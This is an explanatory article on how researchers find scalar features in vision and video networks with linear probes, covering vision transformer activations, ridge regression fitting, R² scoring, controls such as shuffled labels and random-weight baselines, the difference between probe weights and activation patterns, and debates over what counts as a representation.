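# Scalar features and linear probes in vision models

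## Vision networks, their activations and scalar features

A vision network is a neural network that takes images or video as input and computes an output such as a label, a match with a caption, a prediction of hidden pixels or a new clip. In doing so it produces many thousands of intermediate numbers, called activations. No one assigns them meanings during training, but some of them, alone or in a weighted sum, rise and fall with quantities such as brightness, gloss, distance and speed. Such a number or sum is called a scalar feature because it is a single value that varies by degree. The usual tool for finding one is the linear probe, a weighted sum of activations whose weights a researcher fits to predict a quantity known in advance.

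The study of scalar features in vision models is part of interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes as the effort to understand what models learn and why they behave as they do. Most recent work in the field concerns language models. One advantage of vision over text is that many visual quantities have exact values. A researcher can render a ball rolling at two metres per second, then at three, and check whether some number inside the network changes with the speed.

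### From an image to its activations

The standard design is the vision transformer, which Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020). The network first cuts an image into squares of 16 by 16 pixels, called patches, so a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels becomes 14 rows of 14, or 196 patches. Each patch holds 768 colour values (a red, a green and a blue one for each of its 256 pixels). A learned linear map turns those values into a vector, a list of numbers whose length stays the same throughout the network. In ViT-Base, the smallest of the paper's three sizes, that length also happens to be 768.

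The network adds a learned vector to each patch's vector to encode the patch's position, which the network would otherwise have no information about. It also puts an extra vector, the class token, at the front of the sequence. The class token belongs to no patch and gathers information about the whole picture. The patches' vectors are called patch tokens, or simply tokens, at this and every later stage.

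The 197 vectors then pass through a stack of 12 layers in ViT-Base, 24 in ViT-Large or 32 in ViT-Huge. Each layer has two steps. The first, attention, moves information between tokens. The network computes three shorter vectors from each token, called a query, a key and a value. It compares one token's query with the keys of all the others, converts the results into weights that add up to one, and uses these weights to mix the values into an update for that token. A patch of wall can thus take up information from a patch of floor on the far side of the picture. In the second step, a small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each token separately. It expands the token (from 768 numbers to 3,072 in ViT-Base), applies a fixed nonlinear function to each number, and maps the result back to the original size.

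Both steps add their results to the token's existing content. After the eighth layer, a token is therefore the sum of its starting vector and everything the first eight layers have added. Barez and colleagues, like most of the field, call this running total the residual stream. After the last layer, a classifier computes a score for each category from the class token alone.

A network's activation at a layer is the list of numbers it computes there for one input. For the photograph above, that list has 197 × 768, or 151,296, numbers. Researchers seldom use all of them together. Instead, they take the class token or the token of one patch, or average over many tokens, which leaves a list of 768 numbers. Each entry in this shorter list is called a unit, or neuron. The whole list can be treated as a point in activation space, which has one axis per unit. Similar pictures tend to be near each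 other in this space.

### Video, and the models that recur

For video, patches also span time. The first version of V-JEPA, a video model from Meta, takes 16 frames of 224 by 224 pixels and cuts them into blocks two frames deep and 16 pixels on a side, according to *Scaling 4D Representations* (2024). That gives 8 × 14 × 14 = 1,568 tokens. Attention runs across time as well as space, so a token can hold information about motion that no single frame contains. The first linear map takes both frames of a block as input, so it can already respond to differences between them.

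CLIP and DINOv2 come up often. Both are image encoders, networks that turn a picture into vectors for other programs to use. CLIP learned from 400 million pairs of images and texts (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). Each training step takes a batch of N pairs and makes the image and text vectors more alike for the N true pairs and less alike for the N² − N false pairings (*Machine Learning for Brain Disorders*, 2023). DINOv2 uses no text. In *DINOv2*, Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) trained a "student" network to match the output of a "teacher", a slowly updated average of the student, on different crops of one image and on patches hidden from the student. They argue that a caption only approximates what is in an image, and that pixel-level detail may never surface in a network that learns from captions. This argument bears directly on quantities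 that vary by degree.

The two main video encoders, V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2, both learn by predicting hidden blocks of video. V-JEPA 2, trained on more than a million hours of video (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025, *V-JEPA 2*), predicts the vectors that a slowly updated copy of the encoder computes for those blocks. VideoMAE-v2 predicts their pixels. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *VideoMAE V2*, hid about 90 per cent of the blocks from its encoder, which in the largest version has 40 layers and tokens of 1,408 numbers. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (Joseph, Garrido and colleagues, 2026) compares the two encoders because predicting pixels trains a network to keep visual detail, while V-JEPA 2's objective favours temporal structure. This is a reason to expect their internal quantities to differ, but this has to be checked by measurement.

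*Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues, 2026) studies three diffusion models that generate video, Wan 2.1, CogVideoX-1.5 and Open-Sora 2.0. A separate network compresses a clip by a factor of eight in height and width and roughly four in time. A transformer then receives the compressed clip with random noise mixed in and learns to remove the noise. Once trained, it can generate a new video from pure noise in many small steps. Its activations depend on the noise level as well as the content, so a researcher who wants to read a quantity from them has to choose a denoising step as well as a layer.

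### Three things called a feature

Researchers use the word "feature" for at least three different things, often two of them on the same page. If the example is the gloss of a vase, the feature can be the gloss itself, which the vase has whether or not anyone photographs it. It can also be a direction in activation space, a fixed vector along which the activations shift as vases get glossier. Especially in older work, it may be a single unit whose value increases with gloss.

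*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) uses "feature" broadly, for any concept or relation in the input that researchers try to measure or manipulate inside a network. Barez and colleagues use it for a geometric structure in the network's activation space. The glossary of *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes features as attributes or characteristics and adds that these often correspond to directions. In computer vision courses, an image's "feature vector" is the whole activation just before the classifier; a lecture by Krishna and Kamath (2026), *Interpretability*, shows one with 4,096 entries. It is clearer to say "property" or "quantity" for what is in the world, "direction" for the vector, and "unit" for a single entry.

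Individual units often make poor scalar features because many respond to several things that seem unrelated to a human observer, a property called polysemanticity. Their usefulness also depends on the architecture. Inside the MLP step, the nonlinear function acts on each of the 3,072 entries separately, so the individual axes matter to the computation, and Barez and colleagues allow that a single neuron there can serve as a scalar feature. In the residual stream, no operation singles out the axes, so a quantity may lie along any direction in the space.

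### A scalar feature, worked out

One formula covers units and directions alike:

c(x) = w · a(x) + b

Here x is the input, a(x) its activation at a chosen layer, w a list of weights of the same length, and b a constant. The dot means: multiply matching entries and add up the products. Suppose a layer had only three units and some picture produced the activation (2.0, −1.0, 0.5). With w = (0.5, 0.2, −0.4) and b = 0.1, the scalar feature is

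c(x) = 0.5 × 2.0 + 0.2 × (−1.0) + (−0.4) × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.7

A second picture with activation (3.0, −1.0, 0.5) scores 1.2. A third, with (2.4, −2.0, 0.5), scores 0.7, the same as the first picture, although two of its three units differ. The two differences cancel in the score because together they form a vector perpendicular to w. In a layer with 768 units, a scalar feature changes only when the activation moves along w, not when it moves along the 767 directions perpendicular to w. A single unit is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the other weights and b are 0. With w = (1, 0, 0) and b = 0, the first picture scores 2.0.

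The scale of the scores is arbitrary, because doubling w and b doubles every score without changing the direction. Scores are in metres or degrees only when someone has chosen w and b to match measurements in those units, which is called fitting a probe. Weights can also come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained without such measurements to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary.

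The formula doesn't guarantee that c(x) means anything, since random weights also produce a scalar feature. Barez and colleagues use a much stricter definition, which requires a feature to predict a concept and to have a causal effect on how the model behaves with respect to that concept.

### Image properties and scene properties

A matte grey card in full sun and a matte white card in the shade can produce the same pixel values under the same exposure. The light leaving a matte surface is proportional to the light falling on it multiplied by the fraction it reflects. If the grey card receives 100 units of light and reflects 20 per cent, and the white card receives 25 units and reflects 80 per cent, each sends 20 units towards the camera.

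Luminance, the amount of light that arrives from the card, is an image property because the pixels alone determine it. Reflectance, the share of light that the card sends back, is a scene property because it belongs to the world that produced the pixels. Neither a person nor a network could tell which card is in view from the card's pixels alone. Other parts of the picture may help, such as the edge of a shadow or a strip of bright pavement. A network can pass on luminance without this evidence, but it has to combine such cues to estimate reflectance, and its estimate can be wrong, for example if a painter has faked a shadow.

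Speed can also be a property of the image or of the scene. If one ball is twice as far from the camera as another and moves twice as fast, both cover the same number of pixels per frame. Joseph and colleagues label the motion of a simulated ball in pixels per frame, which is an image property. Kneifl and colleagues take their labels from the state of a physics simulator, so theirs are scene properties, including the strength of gravity, which can't be determined from a single frame.

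In many data sets, properties of the scene are correlated with properties of the image. If the lighting never changes, reflectance and luminance are proportional, so a probe fitted to reflectance can score perfectly by using luminance instead. The same is true of speed in metres per second and speed in pixels per frame if the camera and distance are fixed.

### The linear representation hypothesis

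One proposed explanation for why such a simple formula can find anything is the linear representation hypothesis. In its simplest wording, which Lee and colleagues trace to a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues, neural networks "represent input features as directions in activation space", where features are properties of the input. For a quantity that varies by degree, such as the distance to a wall, the activation would move along one fixed direction as the distance grows, and how far it had moved would give the distance.

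The strong version of this hypothesis is that every property a network uses has its own direction. It has counterexamples, such as the circle in which some language models arrange the days of the week, which takes two dimensions. The weak version is only that some properties have directions. It has a good deal of support, including for quantities that vary by degree. For example, language models represent the latitude and longitude of places linearly. But Lee and colleagues observe that the weak version is hard to refute, because it could fail for one property or model and still hold for others. They argue that such a claim is well defined only for a stated model, layer, property and data set.

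The choice of property can greatly affect a linear probe's accuracy. Nanda and colleagues (2023) probed a network trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes distinguished black pieces from white ones with 62 to 75 per cent accuracy. When the researchers relabelled the pieces as "mine" and "yours", accuracy rose to 99 per cent in the same network.

Nearly all the cases in Lee and colleagues' summary of the evidence come from language models. The only vision model is DINOv2, which appears as a counterexample because of how it represents handwritten digits. Vision researchers still often start from the hypothesis. *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (2026) assumes that a single linear projection can read any type of attribute, including colours and materials. Barez and colleagues call the hypothesis a "useful approximation that holds in some settings", and researchers have to test separately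 whether it holds for brightness, depth or speed in a vision network.

Suppose a researcher finds a w and a b for which c(x) closely tracks an object's true distance over thousands of new photographs. The number may represent distance, but it may equally represent the object's height in the frame, since things on the ground appear nearer the horizon the farther away they are. The network may also not use the number at all. Krishna and Kamath warn their students that a good probe shows how recoverable a property is, not that the model relies on it.

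## What a linear probe measures, and the controls it needs

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the linear probe in the form that researchers still use. They compared it to a thermometer because researchers can place many probes throughout a network and read them without disturbing what they measure. Their probes classified images by category, but they noted that the method works with any other label. For a continuous quantity, the usual choice is ridge regression, which is least-squares fitting with a penalty on large weights.

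### Fitting a probe

Suppose a researcher has rendered 2,000 clips of a rolling ball and knows the speed y in each. The network's weights stay frozen, so fitting the probe doesn't change the network. The researcher runs every clip through the network and stores the activations at one layer. If each clip becomes 1,568 tokens of 1,024 numbers, that is about 1.6 million numbers per clip, far too many to fit a weight for each from 2,000 examples. The common remedy is mean pooling, which averages the tokens entry by entry and leaves one vector of 1,024 numbers. Alain and Bengio did this with ResNet-50, an image classifier, averaging over height and width to reduce one layer from 200,704 numbers to 256. For Inception v3, another classifier, whose early layers hold a few million numbers, they kept a fixed random subset instead.

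Next, the researcher sets some clips aside and standardises each unit on the rest, subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so that the penalty treats all units alike. Ridge regression then looks for the weights w and constant b that minimise

L(w, b) = Σᵢ (yᵢ − w · aᵢ − b)² + λ‖w‖²

Here aᵢ is the pooled activation for clip i, ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights, and λ is a number that sets how much large weights cost. The problem has a single best answer, which a formula gives directly:

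w = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹Aᵀ(y − ȳ), b = ȳ

A is the table of standardised activations, with one row per clip, and Aᵀ is the same table with rows and columns swapped. I is the identity matrix, y is the list of speeds and ȳ is their mean. With only one unit, the formula becomes the sum of a × (y − ȳ) divided by λ plus the sum of a². For activations of −1, 0 and 1 and speeds of 2, 4 and 6, the weight is 4/2 = 2 without a penalty and 4/4 = 1 with λ = 2.

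Without the penalty, a probe with 1,024 weights and fewer than 1,024 training clips can match any list of speeds perfectly, even a random one. Shrinking the weights makes this memorising harder. The right λ depends on the data, so the researcher tries several values and keeps the one that predicts best on clips outside the training set. In *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate*, Ghorbani (2026) probed networks that generate human movement from a sentence and tried powers of ten from 0.1 to a million. An earlier round of that study had chosen λ by leaving out one frame at a time, which is a weaker check because other frames of the same movement stay in the training set.

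The final score is R² on test clips that played no part in choosing w, b or λ:

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

where ŷ is the probe's prediction and ȳ is now the mean of the test speeds. If five balls roll at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 metres per second and the probe predicts 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 4.5, the squared errors add up to 0.5 and the squared distances from the mean to 10, so R² is 0.95. A probe that always answers 3 scores 0. One that gets the order backwards scores −3, so zero is not a floor.

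R² depends on the spread of the test data as well as on the probe. A typical error of 0.3 metres per second gives an R² of about 0.96 on those five speeds, but 0 on a set of balls whose speeds typically differ from their mean by about 0.3. The source of the spread also matters. Ghorbani's linear probes predicted the downward acceleration of airborne bodies with an R² of 0.82. But about three quarters of the frames showed bodies that hovered without falling, a common fault of these generators, so the score mostly reflected whether a body floated or fell. When Ghorbani removed the floating bodies and used a set of prompts with many jumps, a linear probe for the rate of fall reached only 0.37.

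### Brightness, speed and the raw input

If the brightness of a 224 by 224 pixel colour photograph is defined as the mean of its 150,528 colour values, it is a weighted sum in which every weight is 1/150,528. A linear probe on the raw pixels therefore predicts brightness with R² = 1, without any network.

The linear map at the start of a vision transformer preserves information about brightness. In ViT-Base its matrix is square, 768 by 768, and the average of the patch tokens is that matrix times the average patch, plus a constant. If the matrix is invertible, as a random matrix almost always is, some weighted sum of the average token's entries recovers the brightness exactly, even if the network is untrained. Later layers add to the tokens without erasing them. A high probe score for brightness deep inside the network therefore shows only that the information has survived, and a low score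 would be more informative.

Speed is different because a single frame doesn't show how fast a ball is rolling, except through motion blur. Measuring speed otherwise requires comparing frames, so a high score needs an explanation. The network may have compared the frames, the probe may have done so, or the clips may reveal speed in some other way, for example if fast balls always start near the left edge.

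A linear probe can do some of the comparison between frames itself. In a video of a white ball of fixed size on a black background, weighting each pixel by its horizontal coordinate makes the weighted sum of a frame proportional to the ball's horizontal position. Using these weights on the last frame and their negatives on the first gives a total proportional to how far the ball has moved to the right. Signed velocity is therefore linear in the raw pixels, as brightness is. Speed regardless of direction is not linear, because the absolute value of a difference can't be written as one number from the first frame plus one from the last. This method also fails when the brightness of balls and backgrounds varies from clip to clip.

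The researcher has to fit the same probe to the raw input, to avoid crediting the network with a quantity that was already linear in the pixels. For a generator that receives a noised clip, the input to test is the noised clip. A baseline at chance does not prove that the network created the information. Esmati and colleagues (2026) found that the internal states of Wan 2.1 linearly separate physically possible videos from impossible ones, although the compressed clip does not, and concluded that the network constructs the signal. Ghorbani re-examined this claim by dividing the compressed clip into a grid of 4 by 4 cells and taking the absolute change from frame to frame in each, a fixed operation with no learned parameters. A linear probe on those numbers ranked the possible video above the impossible one in 77.9 per cent of pairs, while every probe that was linear in the compressed clip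 stayed between 50 and 55 per cent. The input therefore already contained the information, but not in a form that a linear probe could read.

A network with random weights is another baseline, and it can be strong. Alain and Bengio fitted linear probes to the layers of a small handwritten-digit network before training it. The probes' test error fell from 8 to 2 per cent across the random layers, with the largest drop at the first nonlinear function. Random layers compute nonlinear combinations of the pixels, which a linear probe can use as features. In a video network, they also combine neighbouring frames. A researcher can mistake this effect for the result of training unless they compare the trained network with a random-weight copy of the same architecture.

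Comparing a probe's scores across successive layers can help distinguish a quantity that the input supplies from one that has to be computed. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example from text. Its prompts describe a series of turns, such as 90 degrees to the left. Linear probes recovered the direction and angle of each turn with more than 99 per cent accuracy in most layers, as expected, since the prompt states both. The prompt doesn't state which direction the viewer faces after the turns. Probes for that direction did worse in every layer, and in models that had also trained on images, their accuracy rose until about layer 20 of 28 and then declined. In a vision model, brightness is like the stated turns because the input supplies it, while speed is like the final direction because it has to be computed.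 A rise in accuracy with depth doesn't prove that the model computed the quantity, though, since later layers may only rearrange information that was already present.

A researcher can also test a probe by damaging the network's input. In *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, Punzo, Caselli and colleagues (2026) fitted probes that judge whether an event is physically possible, then gave the networks either the same frames in random order or one frame repeated for the whole clip. On MVP, a benchmark of near-identical video pairs, repeating one frame cut the linear probe's score for V-JEPA from 49 to 5 per cent, so still images don't explain the original score. On IntPhys2, a benchmark of simulated scenes, shuffling the frames made no difference to the linear probe's score for V-JEPA 2.1. That probe evidently relied on information that doesn't depend on frame order, so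 its score would be poor evidence for a claim about motion.

### Catching a probe that memorises

If the researcher randomly shuffles the measured speeds among the clips and refits the probe, R² on the test set should be close to zero or below it. A clearly positive score points to a fault in the procedure, such as copies of the same clip in both the training and test sets. Repeating the shuffle many times also shows how high a score can get by chance. In Ghorbani's video test, which had only 360 clips, shuffled labels gave 49.9 per cent on average, but one shuffle in twenty reached 56.7 per cent or more. The best real score, 79.6 per cent, was higher than all 1,000 shuffled scores.

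Shuffling the labels clip by clip does not detect one kind of memorising. Suppose each of 50 toy cars appears in many clips, always at roughly its own speed. A probe could recognise the car and recall its speed, but shuffling would destroy this shortcut along with every other relation between the clips and their speeds. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) describes a control for this kind of memorising, developed for English grammar. Each word in the vocabulary is given a random part of speech, which stays the same wherever the word occurs. A probe can learn this control task only by identifying the word and memorising its label. Hewitt and Liang call the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task its selectivity. For the toy cars, the control would give each car a random speed and keep it fixed across clips.

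Their results for ELMo, a language model of the time, show how much can hide behind equal accuracies:

| Probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe gains a tenth of a point on the real task and more than twenty points on the nonsense task. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and was then the most popular way of restraining probes, did not reliably help. The ranking of layers can also depend on whether they are compared by accuracy or selectivity. ELMo's first layer scored slightly higher than the second on the real task (97.2 against 96.6), but the second had higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the word is easier to identify from the first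 layer.

A probe on images can use position as a similar shortcut. Patches near the bottom usually show nearby ground, and a vision transformer adds a position vector to every patch, so a probe that predicts depth token by token can score well from position alone. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) addresses the same problem in language models, where some positions in a chain of reasoning steps succeed more often than others. One of its controls gives all states at a position the same random label, which a probe can learn only from position. The other shuffles the real labels among the states at each position, which preserves each position's average but removes any other relationship between states and labels. All 50 of the paper's main probes beat this second, stricter control. Both controls would apply directly to image patches.

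How the researcher splits the data matters as much as the labels. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so a random split would put near-copies of training frames in the test set. All frames of a video, and all videos of a scene, should therefore go in the same set. Punzo and colleagues had four clips from each of 253 simulated scenes, 1,012 in total, and split them by scene. Ghorbani kept all movements from one prompt together and added a stricter score, which subtracts each prompt's average from both the true values and the predictions, then correlates what remains. A probe that only recognises the prompt, such as "a person jumps forward", gets no credit under this score.

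Grouping also shows how small a data set really is. Ghorbani's pilot study had 256 movements but only 64 prompts, 12 of them for testing. A baseline that computed the body's balance directly from the network's draft of the movement scored 0.832, while the best linear probe on the activations scored 0.814. The probe has 512 weights and the baseline has one, so the probe needs many more examples. It overtook the baseline somewhere between 52 and 100 training prompts.

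A linear probe for speed can score well on new scenes even if the activations don't move along a single direction as speed grows. For example, each unit might respond only to a narrow band of speeds, one around 1 metre per second, the next around 1.2, and so on. If each unit's weight equals its preferred speed, the weighted sum follows the true speed closely within the range the units cover. Beyond that range, no unit responds and the prediction fails. If the activations instead move steadily along one direction as speed grows, a probe fitted between 1 and 3 metres per second should still work at 4. Testing outside the probe's training range separates the two cases, which a test set from the same range cannot do. For viewing direction, the equivalent test holds out a range of camera angles. Failure is harder to interpret than success, because the network itself may handle speeds poorly if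 they were rare in its training data.

### Linear or nonlinear probes

A nonlinear probe, usually a small multilayer perceptron, can pick up quantities that a weighted sum misses. Researchers disagree about whether that is a strength. The selectivity figures are one argument for keeping probes linear. Another is that a capable probe may itself do the computation that the researcher wants to attribute to the network. If a layer stores the ball's position in the first and last frames, and nothing else about motion, a nonlinear probe can subtract one position from the other, take the absolute value and output the speed, even though the network has done neither step. A linear probe can also do some of the computation itself, as the pixel example showed, and in this case it could do the subtraction.

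A linear probe measures how easily a simple readout can use the information in a layer. Alain and Bengio illustrated this idea by printing the raw bytes of a photograph of a lion beside a smaller version of the picture. The bytes contain more information, but a reader can recognise the lion only from the picture. Similarly, no layer of a network can add information about its input, but later layers can make that information easier to use. Alain and Bengio's probes on ResNet-50 improved almost steadily with depth, from 99 per cent error on the pixels to 31 per cent at the last block.

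Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue the opposite case. For them, the natural aim of probing is to estimate mutual information, the amount by which knowing the activation reduces uncertainty about the property:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

T is the property and R is the representation (the activation). H(T) is the uncertainty about T before R is known, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterward. Any probe's average error, measured as cross-entropy, is at least H(T | R), so subtracting it from H(T) gives a lower bound on the information R carries about T. The best-performing probe gives the tightest bound, however complex it is. On this view, a weak probe just gives a worse estimate, and asking whether the representation holds the structure or the probe has learned the task poses a false choice.

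Pimentel and colleagues use the same mathematics to show that a language model's representation of a sentence contains exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does, provided that no two sentences produce identical representations. They conclude that, in this sense, probing for linguistic properties "may not be a well grounded enterprise at all". The same argument applies to video. A clip determines the ball's speed in pixels per frame, so if no two clips produce identical representations, the representation contains that speed whatever a probe finds. Pimentel and colleagues propose measuring the gain over a control instead, such as a representation that encodes only which word is present. On part-of-speech tagging, the language model BERT gave a higher estimate than such a control in only five of eleven languages.

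Control tasks have critics too. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tests a method that prompts the language model instead of training a separate classifier. The method reached 74.5 per cent accuracy on random part-of-speech labels, just under 20 points below its score on the real ones. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, this makes it the least selective method in the comparison, although the paper's other experiments suggest the opposite. The paper's explanation is that accuracy on random labels is not necessarily due to the probe alone, since the representation helps too. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead counts the bits needed to communicate the labels to someone who already has the activations, including the bits needed to describe the probe. A complicated probe therefore does well only if it saves more bits on the labels than its added complexity requires,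 and researchers don't have to tune it for selectivity.

Ghorbani uses Xu and colleagues' (2020) concept of usable information, which is the information a stated family of probes can extract. Unlike mutual information, it can increase from one layer to the next, and its value depends on the probe family. Comparing two representations is therefore fair only if both get the same kind of probe and equally careful tuning. For example, at each denoising step, a motion generator computes a draft of the finished movement from its last layer. Linear probes predicted the final movement's balance better from that layer than from the draft (R² of 0.84 against 0.72), which seemed to show that the layer held information the draft lacked. With tuned readouts that could be nonlinear, the draft did slightly better than the layer (0.89 against 0.86). The layer held the information in a form that was easier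 for linear probes to use, but the tuned readouts found no more of it there than in the draft.

Punzo and colleagues found a large difference between probe families on MVP, where a pair of videos counts as correct only if the probe judges both correctly. A linear probe on V-JEPA scored 47.5 per cent, and a nonlinear one on averaged tokens scored 87.7 per cent. On IntPhys2 the nonlinear probe did no better than the linear one (45.8 per cent against 48.4). A low linear score is therefore weak evidence that a quantity is absent from the activations, and a high nonlinear score is weak evidence that the network has computed it. It makes sense to report both scores, and to test the raw input and a random-weight network with the same two probe families.

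### What averaging over tokens hides

Mean pooling averages the patch tokens before probing, which limits what any probe can recover. If a small ball covers 4 of 196 patches, its tokens make up about a fiftieth of the mean, and variation in the other 192 patches can hide a value that the ball's tokens encode precisely. A researcher who knows where the ball is can avoid this by probing only its tokens or by fitting a separate probe to each patch.

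Averaging over time is worse for motion. Ghorbani observes that a linear readout of a time-averaged signal gives the same answer for a clip and for any rearrangement of its frames, including the clip played backwards. On raw or compressed video, such a readout can detect that an object vanished and came back only through the small change in the average. The loss may be smaller inside a network, because attention has already mixed information between frames and a single token can hold motion information that survives the averaging. The loss therefore depends on the layer, and a pooled input is an unfair baseline for a pooled layer, because averaging removes the order of events from the input but may not remove it from the layer.

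Average pooling can also create a quantity that no single token contains. If one unit is active in every token that shows part of the ball, its mean over the picture is proportional to the area the ball covers, so a probe on the pooled vector can read the ball's size from that unit.

Attentive probes are small transformers that avoid pooling by receiving all the tokens and learning which ones to combine. On MVP, Punzo and colleagues' attentive probe raised V-JEPA's score further, to 95.0 per cent. With randomised labels, its accuracy on single videos fell from 97 to 51 per cent, so it hadn't simply memorised the benchmark. But it has far more capacity than a linear probe, and Punzo and colleagues caution that the gain can't be attributed to its handling of time alone.

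### Probe weights are not the direction of variation

Even when a probe predicts well, its weights generally don't give the direction along which the activations move when the quantity changes. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2014) explains why for recordings of brain activity, and the argument applies unchanged to artificial networks.

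Let s be the gloss of a vase and n the strength of the lamp above it, varying independently. Suppose a layer has two units with

a₁ = s + n
a₂ = n

The best linear probe for gloss has the weights (1, −1), because a₁ − a₂ = s exactly. The two weights are equal in size even though a₂ carries no information about gloss. Subtracting a₂ removes the lamp's contribution from a₁. When the gloss rises by one and the lamp stays the same, the activation moves by (1, 0), which is 45 degrees away from the probe's weights.

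The mismatch is much larger if the second unit responds to the lamp at a tenth of the strength. With a₂ = 0.1n, the best weights are (1, −10), so the unit that carries no information about gloss appears ten times as important as the one that does. Standardising the units removes the factor of ten but still leaves a₂ with a substantial weight.

Haufe and colleagues distinguish the weights, which they call an extraction filter, from the activation pattern, which describes how the quantity shows up in the measurements. For a single quantity, the pattern follows from the weights by

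p = Σₐw / Var(c)

where Σₐ is the covariance matrix of the activations, which records how each pair of units varies together, and Var(c) is the variance of the probe's output. Each entry of p is the covariance between one unit and the probe's output, up to a common scale. Suppose gloss has a variance of 4 and the lamp a variance of 9. Then a₁ has a variance of 13, a₂ a variance of 9, and their covariance is 9:

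Σₐw = (13 × 1 + 9 × (−1), 9 × 1 + 9 × (−1)) = (4, 0)

Dividing by 4, the variance of the output, gives (1, 0), the direction in which gloss actually moves the activations.

The correction has become routine in brain research. *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome* justifies it with almost the same two-variable example, and *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* applies it because raw weights are often large for sources that only help cancel correlated noise. Vision researchers face the same problem when they want to know which units respond to a quantity, because units in one layer nearly always share a source of variation.

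The ridge penalty also affects the weights. As λ grows, the AᵀA term in the closed form matters less, until w is proportional to Aᵀ(y − ȳ), the covariance of each unit with the quantity. Increasing the penalty therefore turns the probe from the filter towards something close to the pattern. Two researchers can fit probes of similar accuracy to the same layer and report noticeably different directions only because they chose different penalties.

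The right vector depends on its use. The weights suit reading gloss from a new picture, whereas projecting onto the pattern, (1, 0), returns s + n, so a brighter lamp would be mistaken for a glossier vase. Moving the activation along the weights to change the gloss inside the network would also lower the lamp unit, which may matter. The pattern also has a weakness, because it reflects every regularity in the data set. If the glossy vases in the training pictures also tend to be dark, units that respond only to darkness will covary with the probe's output and appear in p, and no calculation on the same pictures can remove them.

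## When a readable quantity counts as represented

Suppose a linear probe predicts distance well on new scenes, beats the same probe on raw pixels and on a random-weight network, and fails when the labels are shuffled. It is tempting to conclude that the network represents distance. Spelled out, the argument has five steps:

1. A weighted sum of the activations predicts distance on data that played no part in fitting it.
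2. The activations therefore carry information about distance.
3. They carry it in a form that later layers can use, since attention and the MLP both begin with weighted sums of a token's entries.
4. The later layers do use it.
5. They use it as a value for distance, and not for something that merely accompanies distance.

Controls on probes support the inference that when a probe predicts a quantity from a layer's activations, those activations contain information about it. It is plausible that the next layer receives this information in the form the probe reads, but this can be false, for instance when the probe reads an average over 196 tokens and the next layer never receives that average. A probe's score is not evidence for or against claims about what later layers do.

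Part of the trouble is that "representation" has several meanings, which Cao distinguishes in her 2022 talk *What are representations for?* Neuroscientists often call a pattern of activity a representation because it varies with something they are interested in. Philosophers and psychologists tend to mean something with a functional role, such as carrying information for a user. Probing finds representations in the neuroscientists' sense, but readers easily take the result in the philosophers' sense.

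### Information, use and error

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes that a pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform its task, and the pattern could in principle misrepresent the property. She wrote these conditions for language models, but they apply equally well to vision networks. The philosopher Nicholas Shea describes a similar combination, in which internal items stand in exploitable relations to the world, such as correlation, and interact in internal processes that serve some task.

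The information condition is either too strict or too lenient, depending on the definition of information. On the philosopher Fred Dretske's definition, a state carries the information that a lamp is on only if the lamp is on. As *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out, equating representation with information in this sense would rule out misrepresentation. Mutual information allows for error, because it only requires the activation to reduce uncertainty about the lamp. But this requirement is easy to meet, even for raw pixels. Pimentel and colleagues' argument implies that any layer that keeps all inputs distinct carries all the information the pixels carry.

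The use condition excludes most of these cases. In *Representation in LLMs*, Mallory distinguishes the dimensions along which a medium can vary from those that the operations on it respond to. A token of 768 numbers can vary along 768 directions, but if the next layers respond to only 200 of them, a probe can read a quantity that lies along the others even though the network does not use it.

One objection is that use depends on the task. Harding's condition concerns the task the system is performing, so the same activations could represent distance when a model describes a street and fail to represent it when the model names a breed of dog. *Representation in large language models* (2025) accepts this for Harding's practical purposes but argues that a general account should avoid it. The problem is acute at the last layer of an encoder such as DINOv2, because whether anything uses the distance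 there depends on the program that someone attaches. A further, practical difficulty is that the overall algorithm a language model follows is opaque, as *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) observes, which makes it hard to say what proper use would look like. The same is true of most vision models.

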